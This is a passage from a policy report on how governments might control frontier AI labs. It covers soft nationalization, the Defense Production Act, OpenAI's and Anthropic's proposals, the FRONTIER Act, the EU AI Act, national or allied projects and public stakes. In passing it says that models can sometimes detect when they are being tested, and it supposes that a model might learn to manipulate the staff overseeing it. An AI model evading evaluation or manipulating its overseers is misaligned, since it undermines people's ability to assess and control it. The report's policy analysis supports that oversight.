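Under every bargain in the previous section, the lab would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. Supporters of binding control want an official or a court to make the final decision and enforce it with fines and binding orders. The labs would keep their owners and sell their products, much as drug makers do, but they would have to follow the rules whether or not they agreed to them.

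### Soft nationalization

The government could gain this kind of control through a series of policy measures instead of one large law. In 2024 a group of AI policy researchers called this gradual process "soft nationalization", in which officials steer private labs but leave their owners in place. They were predicting how the United States would react to national security worries, not recommending it.

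They grouped the possible measures by what the government would control, and ranked them from mild to severe.

| What the government controls | Milder measures | More severe measures |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Inspections; permanent government liaisons inside the lab | Seats on the board; approval of senior executives |
| Operations | Reports on large training runs and major customers | Licences to train or sell a model; a ban on some research |
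| Security | Required cybersecurity practices; clearances for key staff | Classified research; limits on where researchers may travel |
| Finance | A special tax or a cap on profits | Equity stakes, up to a full buyout |

The researchers expected officials to combine such measures before they tried to change a lab's ownership. Google and Microsoft run AI through much of their business, and their shareholders would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. American policymakers also tend to credit private competition for the country's lead. Most importantly, a package of measures might give officials what they wanted without a change of ownership. In one scenario, China builds swarms of autonomous drones in 2029, and Washington responds without buying a lab. It requires clearances for key researchers, restricts what they may share abroad, puts its own representatives on the labs' boards and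 demands permits for advanced chips.

The prediction fits the events of June 2026 fairly well. That month, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's customers and obtained a promise of staff and computing time for government testers. But the term is too broad. The government inspects and licenses banks and airlines, and few people would call that soft nationalization. The idea is more useful as a warning that separate measures add up, so that officials could end up controlling a lab without Congress ever voting on whether they should.

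### What the Defense Production Act could compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is one of the broadest powers the government already has, and Zelikow and colleagues would keep it in reserve. Under the act, a company must normally accept a "rated order" and fill it before its other orders. In March 2020 President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. An agency could likewise use it to get computing time from a cloud company before commercial customers do, or to get priority access to a model that a lab already sells.

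A rated order is much less useful for a model that the lab uses only internally. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not recently sold. Courts have not settled whether the government could order a lab to build a product it has never offered, such as a version of its model without safeguards.

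In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the act's power to demand information. It required companies to report training runs that used more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations), their security measures and the results of their safety tests. Critics argued that Congress had meant this power for surveys of the defence industry, not for continuous oversight of a technology. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on that argument.

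The act sets no safety test that a model must pass, and nothing in it plainly allows an official to forbid a release. The president may allocate scarce materials and facilities, so an official who wanted to stop a launch could try to assign the lab's computing power to something else. That would stretch the act about as far as the June directive stretched export law. The government also cannot use the act to take a model's weights, because Congress let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953. Most of the remaining powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

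### OpenAI's blueprint

Two labs have told Congress what a purpose-built law should contain. OpenAI's blueprint of 2 June 2026 proposes compulsory testing but would let the developer decide whether to launch. Congress would first give CAISI a permanent legal basis, more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers. Once CAISI had enough skilled staff, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend changes, and the developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

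OpenAI also wants outside assessors, certified by CAISI, to periodically review models in internal use and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It suggests barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not had a recognized safety evaluation. The government could do that quickly, since it already controls its own purchases.

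Fatima Faisal Khan, who reviewed the blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that a test is not really a gate if the tester cannot withhold permission. She likens it to a well-funded government red team with a duty to disclose its findings. The deadline weakens the test further, because more models would be released untested whenever CAISI was overloaded. She would prefer to give CAISI a limited extension. Khan accepts that OpenAI has a legitimate reason to avoid a single government censor, but a lawsuit after a catastrophe would not undo the damage.

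She is also concerned about the timing of OpenAI's proposal that federal law replace state laws on the same risks. Congress can override a state law with one sentence of legislation, but CAISI would need years to develop reliable tests for recursive self-improvement or for loss of control over a model. If Congress overrode California's SB 53, which is already in force, before the federal tests were ready, there would be little enforcement in the meantime.

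### Anthropic's proposal to block releases

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and two days before the Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's newest models offline. Anthropic goes further than OpenAI by saying there should ultimately be a way "to block or deter deployment" of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and it gives lawmakers options for doing so.

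Developers would test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. An outside evaluator would get the unredacted report and access to the most capable models, and would publish a review. A government agency would then look for any of four violations:

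1. The developer did not complete or publish the required documents.
2. The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
3. The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
4. The developer's own assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed with their safeguards, still posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

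Anthropic defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute to significant death, injury, or damage." The definition includes no figures, but Anthropic recommends following SB 53, which sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

Several of the options protect companies from an agency that overreaches. Congress could make the agency go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. It could also let the agency act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of risk. Under that limit, the agency would have no grounds to intervene if an evaluator without access to secret intelligence approved a model that the NSA knew to be dangerous. The design also relies heavily on evaluators whom the developers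 choose, so Anthropic suggests that officials could rate them and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress's own design began as part of a much larger proposal. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have required licensed auditors to inspect, every six months, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

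Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the drafters split up the bill because it would have gone to as many as eight committees. The rules on catastrophic risk became a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Three Republican and three Democratic sponsors introduced it on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the bill is known, would place heavier duties on bigger developers:

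- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report when it releases the model, and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the department and hire an outside auditor every year. It would normally report on the risks of its internal models every three months.
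- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also face continuing assessment by a licensed "independent verification organization".

If a lab promises in its framework to run two biological weapons tests before each release, the auditor would check that it ran both, and the verifier would judge whether two were enough. Illinois's SB 315, one of the three state laws on which OpenAI builds its blueprint, requires an outside audit and so goes further than California's law, which relies mainly on self-reporting. Khan objects that a company could pass OpenAI's version of the audit by following a weak framework that it wrote itself, and the same objection applies to any audit of this kind.

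The verifier would apply the FRONTIER Act's cost-benefit test, under which a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. This test could permit considerable risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people has an expected loss of ten lives. At the roughly $14 million per life that the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety rules, that comes to $140 million, and a popular model could easily produce larger benefits. A verifier could give extra weight to disasters, but the bill contains no instruction to do so. Anthropic's fourth violation, by contrast, makes no allowance for benefits.

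Most violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day. The strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed a present or impending catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and would also cover modified versions of the model. It would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order. A final order would also need a written statement of the facts and reasons.

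The lab in the previous section discovered in February that its internal model could break into a well-defended network, four months before it planned to sell the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that judged the danger imminent would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary, who could stop the lab's own programmers from using the model. None of the bargains would allow that. However, the discovery alone would not trigger the lab's own 72-hour duty to report, which covers "critical safety incidents" such as stolen weights, actual harm or loss of control. Unless the verifier noticed the capability first, officials might not hear of it until the lab's next quarterly report.

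### The European Union's powers

The European Union already has binding rules. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The act presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's figure. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them.

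The Commission usually starts by asking for documents. If those are not enough, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand online access to the model or even its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in $350 billion in 2024, so the maximum fine based on that year's revenue would have been more than $10 billion. By comparison, one continuing violation of the FRONTIER Act would cost a company at most $365 million a year.

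The EU's powers mainly concern products on its market. They do little to control a model that an American lab uses only for its own research, and they exclude systems built solely for military or national security purposes. A developer can also avoid them by staying out of Europe, though it would lose many customers.

American law could also stop a lab from giving the Commission access to a model. During the June shutdown, Anthropic needed a US licence to let any foreign national use Fable 5. If the Commission's powers had begun two months earlier, the company might have faced a European demand for access that it could not legally meet. The Commission could still have kept the model off the European market, but it would have had to decide without testing the model.

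### Can the rules keep up?

Opponents of binding law say it would be obsolete by the time it took effect, and the thresholds based on training operations support their argument. Researchers keep getting the same performance from less computing, so a model that needs 10^26 operations today may need far fewer in a few years. The FRONTIER Act recognizes that efficiency changes, but it allows officials only to raise the threshold. If a small company trained a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold, officials would have to go back to Congress to bring it under the law. The sponsors could fix this by letting officials adjust the figure in both directions. Anthropic suggests eventually defining the threshold by what a model can do.

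Definitions can also take years to settle. Khan points to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the government still had not settled on a definition of the incidents companies must report.

Supporters answer that Congress can write the duty into law and leave the details to people who can change them. The American bill would have the Commerce Department review its minimum requirements every year, and each developer would choose its own tests within them. The department would still have to propose each change publicly, consider comments and give reasons, which is slow but keeps an official from rewriting the rules to suit a favoured company. The objection is strong for testing methods, which change with every generation of models, and a law should say little about them. It is much weaker for the duties to report a theft of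 weights or admit an inspector, which do not depend on how a model works.

### Can officials judge the models?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared the system he wants to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines may fly them. The FAA, however, relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that few FAA staff fully understood repeatedly forced their noses down. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft but didn't know enough to use it in time.

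CAISI would start from a weaker position than the FAA did. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up to ten times its present budget. Khan thinks CAISI would have the most trouble paying for expert staff, whom the labs can pay far more, and for classified computers. Testing a finished model costs much less than training one.

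The FRONTIER Act would deal with the shortage by having private verifiers do most of the technical work. Hardly any such firms exist, and the labs would be their customers. To keep verifiers honest, the bill would require them to be independent of the industry and let the government revoke a verifier's licence if it approves models that turn out to be too risky. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits, which might attract more firms but would give them one less reason to be careful.

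Khan proposes a simpler answer, which is for the government to inspect the labs itself. Certified private assessors make sense when there are too many inspections for the government to handle, but there are only about five frontier labs, few enough for government inspectors to cover. Those inspectors would also have easier access to secret intelligence about weapons and foreign hackers. CAISI would still need to hire people from the labs, so Congress would have to limit how soon they could inspect a former employer or go back to work for it. With so few labs to cover, it looks like money and good hiring rules could largely solve the lack of expertise.

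### Rules written with the labs' help

Since the labs know the most about their models, they are bound to influence any law that governs them. OpenAI published a complete plan the same week Congress got its first comprehensive draft. Khan warns that a ready-made plan, presented as urgent, tempts lawmakers to adopt it instead of doing their own work.

She expects the most lasting influence to come through measurement. OpenAI proposes that CAISI work with the labs to develop ways of measuring recursive self-improvement, using data the labs supply. If the benchmark missed the most worrying signs, even a strict law would rarely apply. She recommends that the government publish the methods, have outsiders check them and keep the final say over their content.

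Large companies can also bear costs that would put a small one out of business. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues that applying the FRONTIER Act's duties only to companies that spend heavily on AI spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. This protects most startups, but a fast-growing company would have to start paying for audits and verification just as it began to threaten the leaders.

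The record so far does not suggest that the labs dictated the outcome. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. The bill's sponsors went beyond OpenAI's plan by including emergency orders, and extended those orders to internal use. But the FRONTIER Act and the earlier draft both use the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds from California's law, which both labs cite as a model. The FRONTIER Act and the labs' plans also focus on catastrophes and say little about fraud, discrimination or lost jobs, though the earlier draft addressed fraud and employment. That focus suits the labs, as Khan notes, but it also keeps a new regulator's task manageable.

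### Power that nobody planned to give

A president already has considerable power over a lab through export controls, the Defense Production Act and federal contracts, although Congress never designed those laws to work together. The June directive demonstrated that power. A Miami Herald commentary observed that a regulator could now treat a finished product as a security problem and "act before a court weighs in". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* predicts that such interventions will become more common as models grow more capable.

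Supporters of legislation argue that officials will act in an emergency whatever the law says, so Congress should specify when they may stop a model and what they have to prove. Some people who fear such intervention conclude instead that the government should have no power to stop a model. The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to describe the danger, and an order could lapse or be set aside. By contrast, the letter to Anthropic took effect without public notice and relied on a contested reading of export law.

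One remaining weakness is that the commerce secretary would decide alone, after consulting an under secretary whom he appoints and whose agreement he does not need. That is a lot of power for one politician in a department that also promotes American business. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are already investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions on chip exports. The investigation has not established that they did. But a company ordered to withdraw its model would want a decision-maker who does not face such questions, and Anthropic's option of making the agency go to court would better provide one.

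A new law would also leave the old ones in place unless Congress narrowed them. A secretary who could not show an imminent catastrophe might send another export letter instead. For the new law's limits to bind officials, Congress would have to state that they may restrict domestic access to a model only through the new procedure.

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of these rules. In September Obernolte told an industry conference that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a vote in December. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. Lawmakers still disagreed about whether it should override state laws.

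That question has divided them since June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the original draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Unions and consumer groups objected to its limits on state law. Lau and colleagues cite a later Politico report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

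The bill will expire with the current Congress at the start of January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus already has more than two dozen members from both parties. Ending debate in the Senate normally takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

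Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry and prefers the voluntary White House Accord. He could still accept a narrow law, since the Accord's signatories agreed that legislation might eventually make sense. Requirements for independent audits and incident reports have the best chance of becoming law, because both the large labs and many safety advocates support them. Giving an official the power to stop a release will be harder, and Trump may want to keep the less constrained powers he has already used.

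### The five questions under binding rules

Binding rules would leave ownership and most of the costs with the labs, but would change who can see inside a lab and who can stop a release. The American bill would apply earlier in a model's life than the European act.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The lab pays for its models, audits, verification and registration; the government pays for most of its own oversight | The lab pays for its models and its own tests; the Commission pays for its staff |
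| Who owns the model? | The lab | The lab |
| Who may inspect it? | Outside auditors and licensed verifiers, including for internal use; the Commerce Department receives their findings | The Commission's AI Office and experts it appoints |
| Who may halt a release? | The commerce secretary, in case of imminent catastrophic risk; the order can also stop development or internal use | The Commission, within the EU |
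| Who decides military and intelligence use? | The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity, so the decision stays with the government and its contracts | The member states; the act excludes systems used only for defence or national security |

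## The case for a state-led project or public ownership

Even under the FRONTIER Act, private companies would choose which models to build and officials would check them. Some people want the state to direct development or own part of the companies doing it. They often call this "nationalization" or "a Manhattan Project for AI", but those labels cover three proposals that would change different things.

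In a national project, the US government would direct the development of the most advanced AI. In an allied partnership, several democracies would share the cost while private companies built the AI. Under public equity, the government would own shares in the labs, but their managers would keep running them. A government could adopt any of these without the others. It could own half of OpenAI without setting its research plans, or direct a secret project in which every engineer worked for a private contractor.

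### A national project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the best-known call for a national project in its November 2024 annual report. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes its request for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at all cognitive work. The commission wanted the program for security reasons, because it feared what China could do if it built AGI first.

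The commission recommended more modest legal steps than the programme's name suggests. Congress would fund the programme and let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority for government orders under the Defense Production Act. Unlike the wartime contractors, the companies would presumably own the facilities they ran. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence that Beijing was racing to build AGI.

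Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, predicted something closer to the original in "The Project", a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to step in by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred of the labs' best researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would build an enormous computing cluster for them. He thought the labs might join more or less voluntarily, in a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The government would then have to pay for the project but not buy the companies.

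Aschenbrenner doubts that a start-up can keep its model weights from Chinese intelligence. He also expects AI to automate AI research, which could compress years of progress into months. He would rather have an official chain of command than a chief executive decide how fast to go. A company in sole control of the resulting AI might be able to overpower the government. Officials could abuse that power too, but he trusts courts, elections and military tradition more than a corporate board.

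*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, also starts from the labs' weak defences against spies. The Harrises worry too about the people who would control the finished system, and want checks on them from the beginning.

The US government has not started such a project. The closest effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to connect the Department of Energy's laboratories and supercomputers with AI models. In his order, Trump compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research, and the frontier labs still build their models separately.

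If a lab refused to join a national project, contracts would not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might use the Defense Production Act to claim so many chips for the project that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as nationalization, without a change of ownership. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

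### What a single project could do about safety

Competing labs have a reason to relax their own rules. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was getting ahead. A single project could adopt one set of thresholds for pausing, and no American competitor could gain by ignoring them. She interviewed safety and governance experts and worked out how a project might use this advantage, but she takes no position on whether AI development should be centralized.

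Her design begins by requiring technical staff to report to the project's leaders on a regular schedule, and also whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount or a model showed one of a list of worrying abilities. The threshold for reporting an ability would be well below the threshold for stopping work, to give leaders time to prepare. Urgent warnings would travel over something like CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

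Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run. The request would go to one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff would then have to justify the pause within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A saboteur could use this rule to disrupt the project, but only briefly. The president could also order a halt, for instance if a foreign government threatened to attack.

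The project would also stop at fixed checkpoints: before training, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before anyone gave it access to new systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is below a set level. A board would then have to approve the next step by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause at some point.

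In the February example, programmers were already using the model when an employee discovered how well it could hack. Under these rules, the board would have voted before the programmers got the model in January. The test might still have missed the ability, since models can sometimes detect when people are testing them. But the employee who found it could have stopped further training that day, without waiting for a quarterly report to reach Washington.

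The board would need an act of Congress, because an advisory body could not bind the project. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board as a partial model. That board has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the law requires them to be experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but can reject them, so the AI board would have stronger powers. A separate team would estimate the risk at each checkpoint but not manage it, because people who want to proceed tend to find the risk acceptable. A special inspector general could audit the whole project.

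She would also have a national laboratory such as Sandia develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. This work could take place outside the secret part of the project, which would make it easier for foreign scientists to help.

Congress could require much of this from private labs. It could give their employees a protected way to dissent, demand safety cases and create a board with the power to stop a model. A single project could also end the competition between domestic labs, which a law cannot easily do, but foreign competition would remain. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that leaders might accept some risk of catastrophe because they fear being overtaken by an adversary. A project that Congress had set up in order to race would have particular trouble using its own safeguards to slow or stop its work.

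### An allied partnership

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States build frontier models with allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries. Companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic would be partners. People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter programme. The United States led that programme, allies paid for part of it, and Lockheed Martin was the main contractor. The programme also became notorious for delays and rising costs.

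Under Belfield's proposal, the US government would arrange the deal, find land and electricity for a site in the United States, and guard it. The allies would contribute money and things that America lacks. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes the chips, Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap power. The companies would build the computing cluster, train the models and earn profits from them.

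The partnership would grow in five stages:

1. The members agree on a pilot and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before the factories have made them.
2. They build a cluster, train one frontier model and give the members access to it.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two.
4. Private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, then release them to others when the next generation arrives.
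5. The partnership becomes a place to negotiate limits with China and verify them.

Members could use a finished model over the internet, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, much as an enrichment plant sends fuel to nuclear power stations. If it sent the weights, inspectors would have to make sure nobody copied them or retrained the model for dangerous purposes.

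Belfield ranks the partnership against continued private development and a purely national project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| | Private companies | National project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
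| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate. His main argument for the partnership's safety is that it would be hard to run in secret. Parliaments would debate the cost, and allies and investors would want to know what they were paying for. An American president could not easily use the system for a surprise attack if several governments had to agree. But Belfield doubts that the United States would give its allies a vote. He expects it to consult them and then make the decisions itself, so their main protection would be the right to leave.

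Legally, the members would need an international agreement and many years of funding from their legislatures. The fourth stage would also require the US government to decide which American companies could buy chips at home. Export controls do not give the government that power, and the Defense Production Act might not either.

Events since 2024 have weakened one of Belfield's arguments and complicated another. He thought governments would have to share the cost of computing clusters because spending hundreds of billions of dollars would strain even the largest companies. Four companies planned to invest $725 billion in 2026 without such help. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June, it made no exception for allies. The cutoff gives European governments a stronger reason to want a guaranteed place in a joint project, but it also makes it harder for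 them to trust one in which Washington has the final say.

Belfield considers whether the allies might build their own project using Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. He calls this a second-best option, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Threatening to build it might still help the allies get better terms.

### Public shares in the labs

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal mainly concerns who gets the money and who makes the decisions. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, Sanders argues that because AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge and on what millions of people have created, the public should own part of it and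 be able to slow it down.

Newsday reported that the tax would apply to any company whose annual receipts from AI exceed $200 million, including those that reach this figure later. Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the bill covers AI data centres and advanced robotics as well as models. A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from its AI work, and the two parts could not share directors or lend to each other. The bill text published by Senator Bernie Sanders's office delays the tax on such a company until it completes the separation or reaches the deadline.

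Ninety days is very short. AT&T took almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982, and telephone exchanges are easier to divide than software. Google, for example, uses the same models in its search engine that it sells to other companies.

The shares would go into a fund run by a seven-member commission. The president would choose the members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of its average market value, according to BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation. Sanders estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, so the first payment would be $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American.

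The commission would also vote the shares. In a company with one vote per share, half the votes are enough to block a proposal but not to pass one. But shareholders usually vote on directors and mergers, not on whether to release a model. The commission would have to work through the directors, who meet every few weeks or months and rely on managers for information. It could replace a reckless chief executive over time, but in an emergency it would be a poor substitute for an inspector.

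R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would tax the receipts of companies that have no profits to share, leaving them less to reinvest. This is a misreading, because the companies would pay the tax in stock, not cash. But the institute is probably right that the labs would find it harder to grow, since investors who had just lost half their holdings would demand better terms before investing more.

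American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, worries that one owner would have representatives on every AI company's board. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, but its representatives would all have the same goals. Someone who wants the labs to slow down together might consider a shared owner an advantage. The ban would then be a problem for Sanders too, because it could prevent the commission from asking every lab to delay its next model.

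Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that a government cannot regulate companies neutrally while it owns part of them. The conflict grows with the stake. If the government forced a lab worth $1.4 trillion to withdraw a model and the lab lost a tenth of its value, a 5 percent stake would lose $7 billion and a 50 percent stake would lose $70 billion. Officials who were counting on the annual payments would have a reason to leave the model on the market.

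The companies would probably also sue. The Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether a tax on owning shares is direct. Investors could argue that the government was taking their property without compensation. Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders had no cosponsors when he introduced the bill. It will expire with the current Congress in January.

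### Smaller stakes and full nationalization

The Trump administration has shown interest in much smaller holdings. On 5 June Trump said a government stake in AI companies could be "a partnership with the American public", according to Columbia Gorge News. Fortune cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would use the shares to finance Trump Accounts, the government's new savings accounts for children. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) described talks about one such holding in July. An anonymous source said Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the administration.

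Some of the labs' leaders like the general idea, but their proposals would not give the public half the votes. OpenAI's Sam Altman has called for a public fund that would spread the gains from AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income (Quartz, 2026).

Intel is the precedent for a smaller stake. In August 2025 the government invested $8.9 billion in the chipmaker for 9.9 percent of its stock and took no board seat. When *Time* asked whether he might do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump replied "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking this autumn. On the Intel terms, that stake would give the public some of the profits but no say over OpenAI's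 models.

The government has already made many such deals. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 that involved shares or the right to acquire them, at a cost of around $30 billion. Analysts told Mint that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. Earlier administrations usually took stakes during wars or financial crises and with the approval of Congress, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump has also considered buying into Nvidia, but said in November that he was concerned about legal problems such as insider trading. Because the president decides which chips Nvidia may export, he would know a good deal about its future sales.

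Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven points out that a president cannot create one by executive order. A permanent fund holding shares in the labs would need a statute, even if the labs gave the shares willingly.

The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman goes further than Sanders and argues for nationalization. Full public ownership is attractive because no private shareholder could profit from a dangerous release and no chief executive could overrule an elected government. Buying both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost the federal government over $2 trillion at recent valuations, about a third of what it spends in a year. If it seized them instead, the Fifth Amendment would still require it to pay a fair price.

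Either way, nationalization would require an act of Congress. In 1952 President Truman took over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Belfield considers nationalization very unlikely because of the cost, the lawsuits and the government's lack of recent experience in running large companies. Nationalization would not by itself produce democratic control. Unless Congress created an independent body, the owner's powers would go to the president and the agencies that report to him.

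### Would a national project start a race?

The most common objection to a national project is that China would respond with one of its own, or speed up its existing efforts. Supporters reply that the race is already under way. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from SCSP, a Washington think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, counts at least two Chinese national programmes that openly aim at AGI, both at research institutes in Beijing, while the United States has none. However, a programme can openly aim at AGI without being a crash programme, and Chinese companies train many of the country's best models.

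Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use game theory to study when two countries would race. Their model, published by the RAND Corporation, has each country choose either a careful pace or a faster one that neglects safety. It makes several strong assumptions:

- Exactly one country builds AGI. That country gets a benefit A, and the other gets a smaller benefit B.
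- Two countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of winning. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than half.
- If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c, which stands for accidents, misuse or war.
- The countries choose at the same time, know the same facts and value the outcomes equally.

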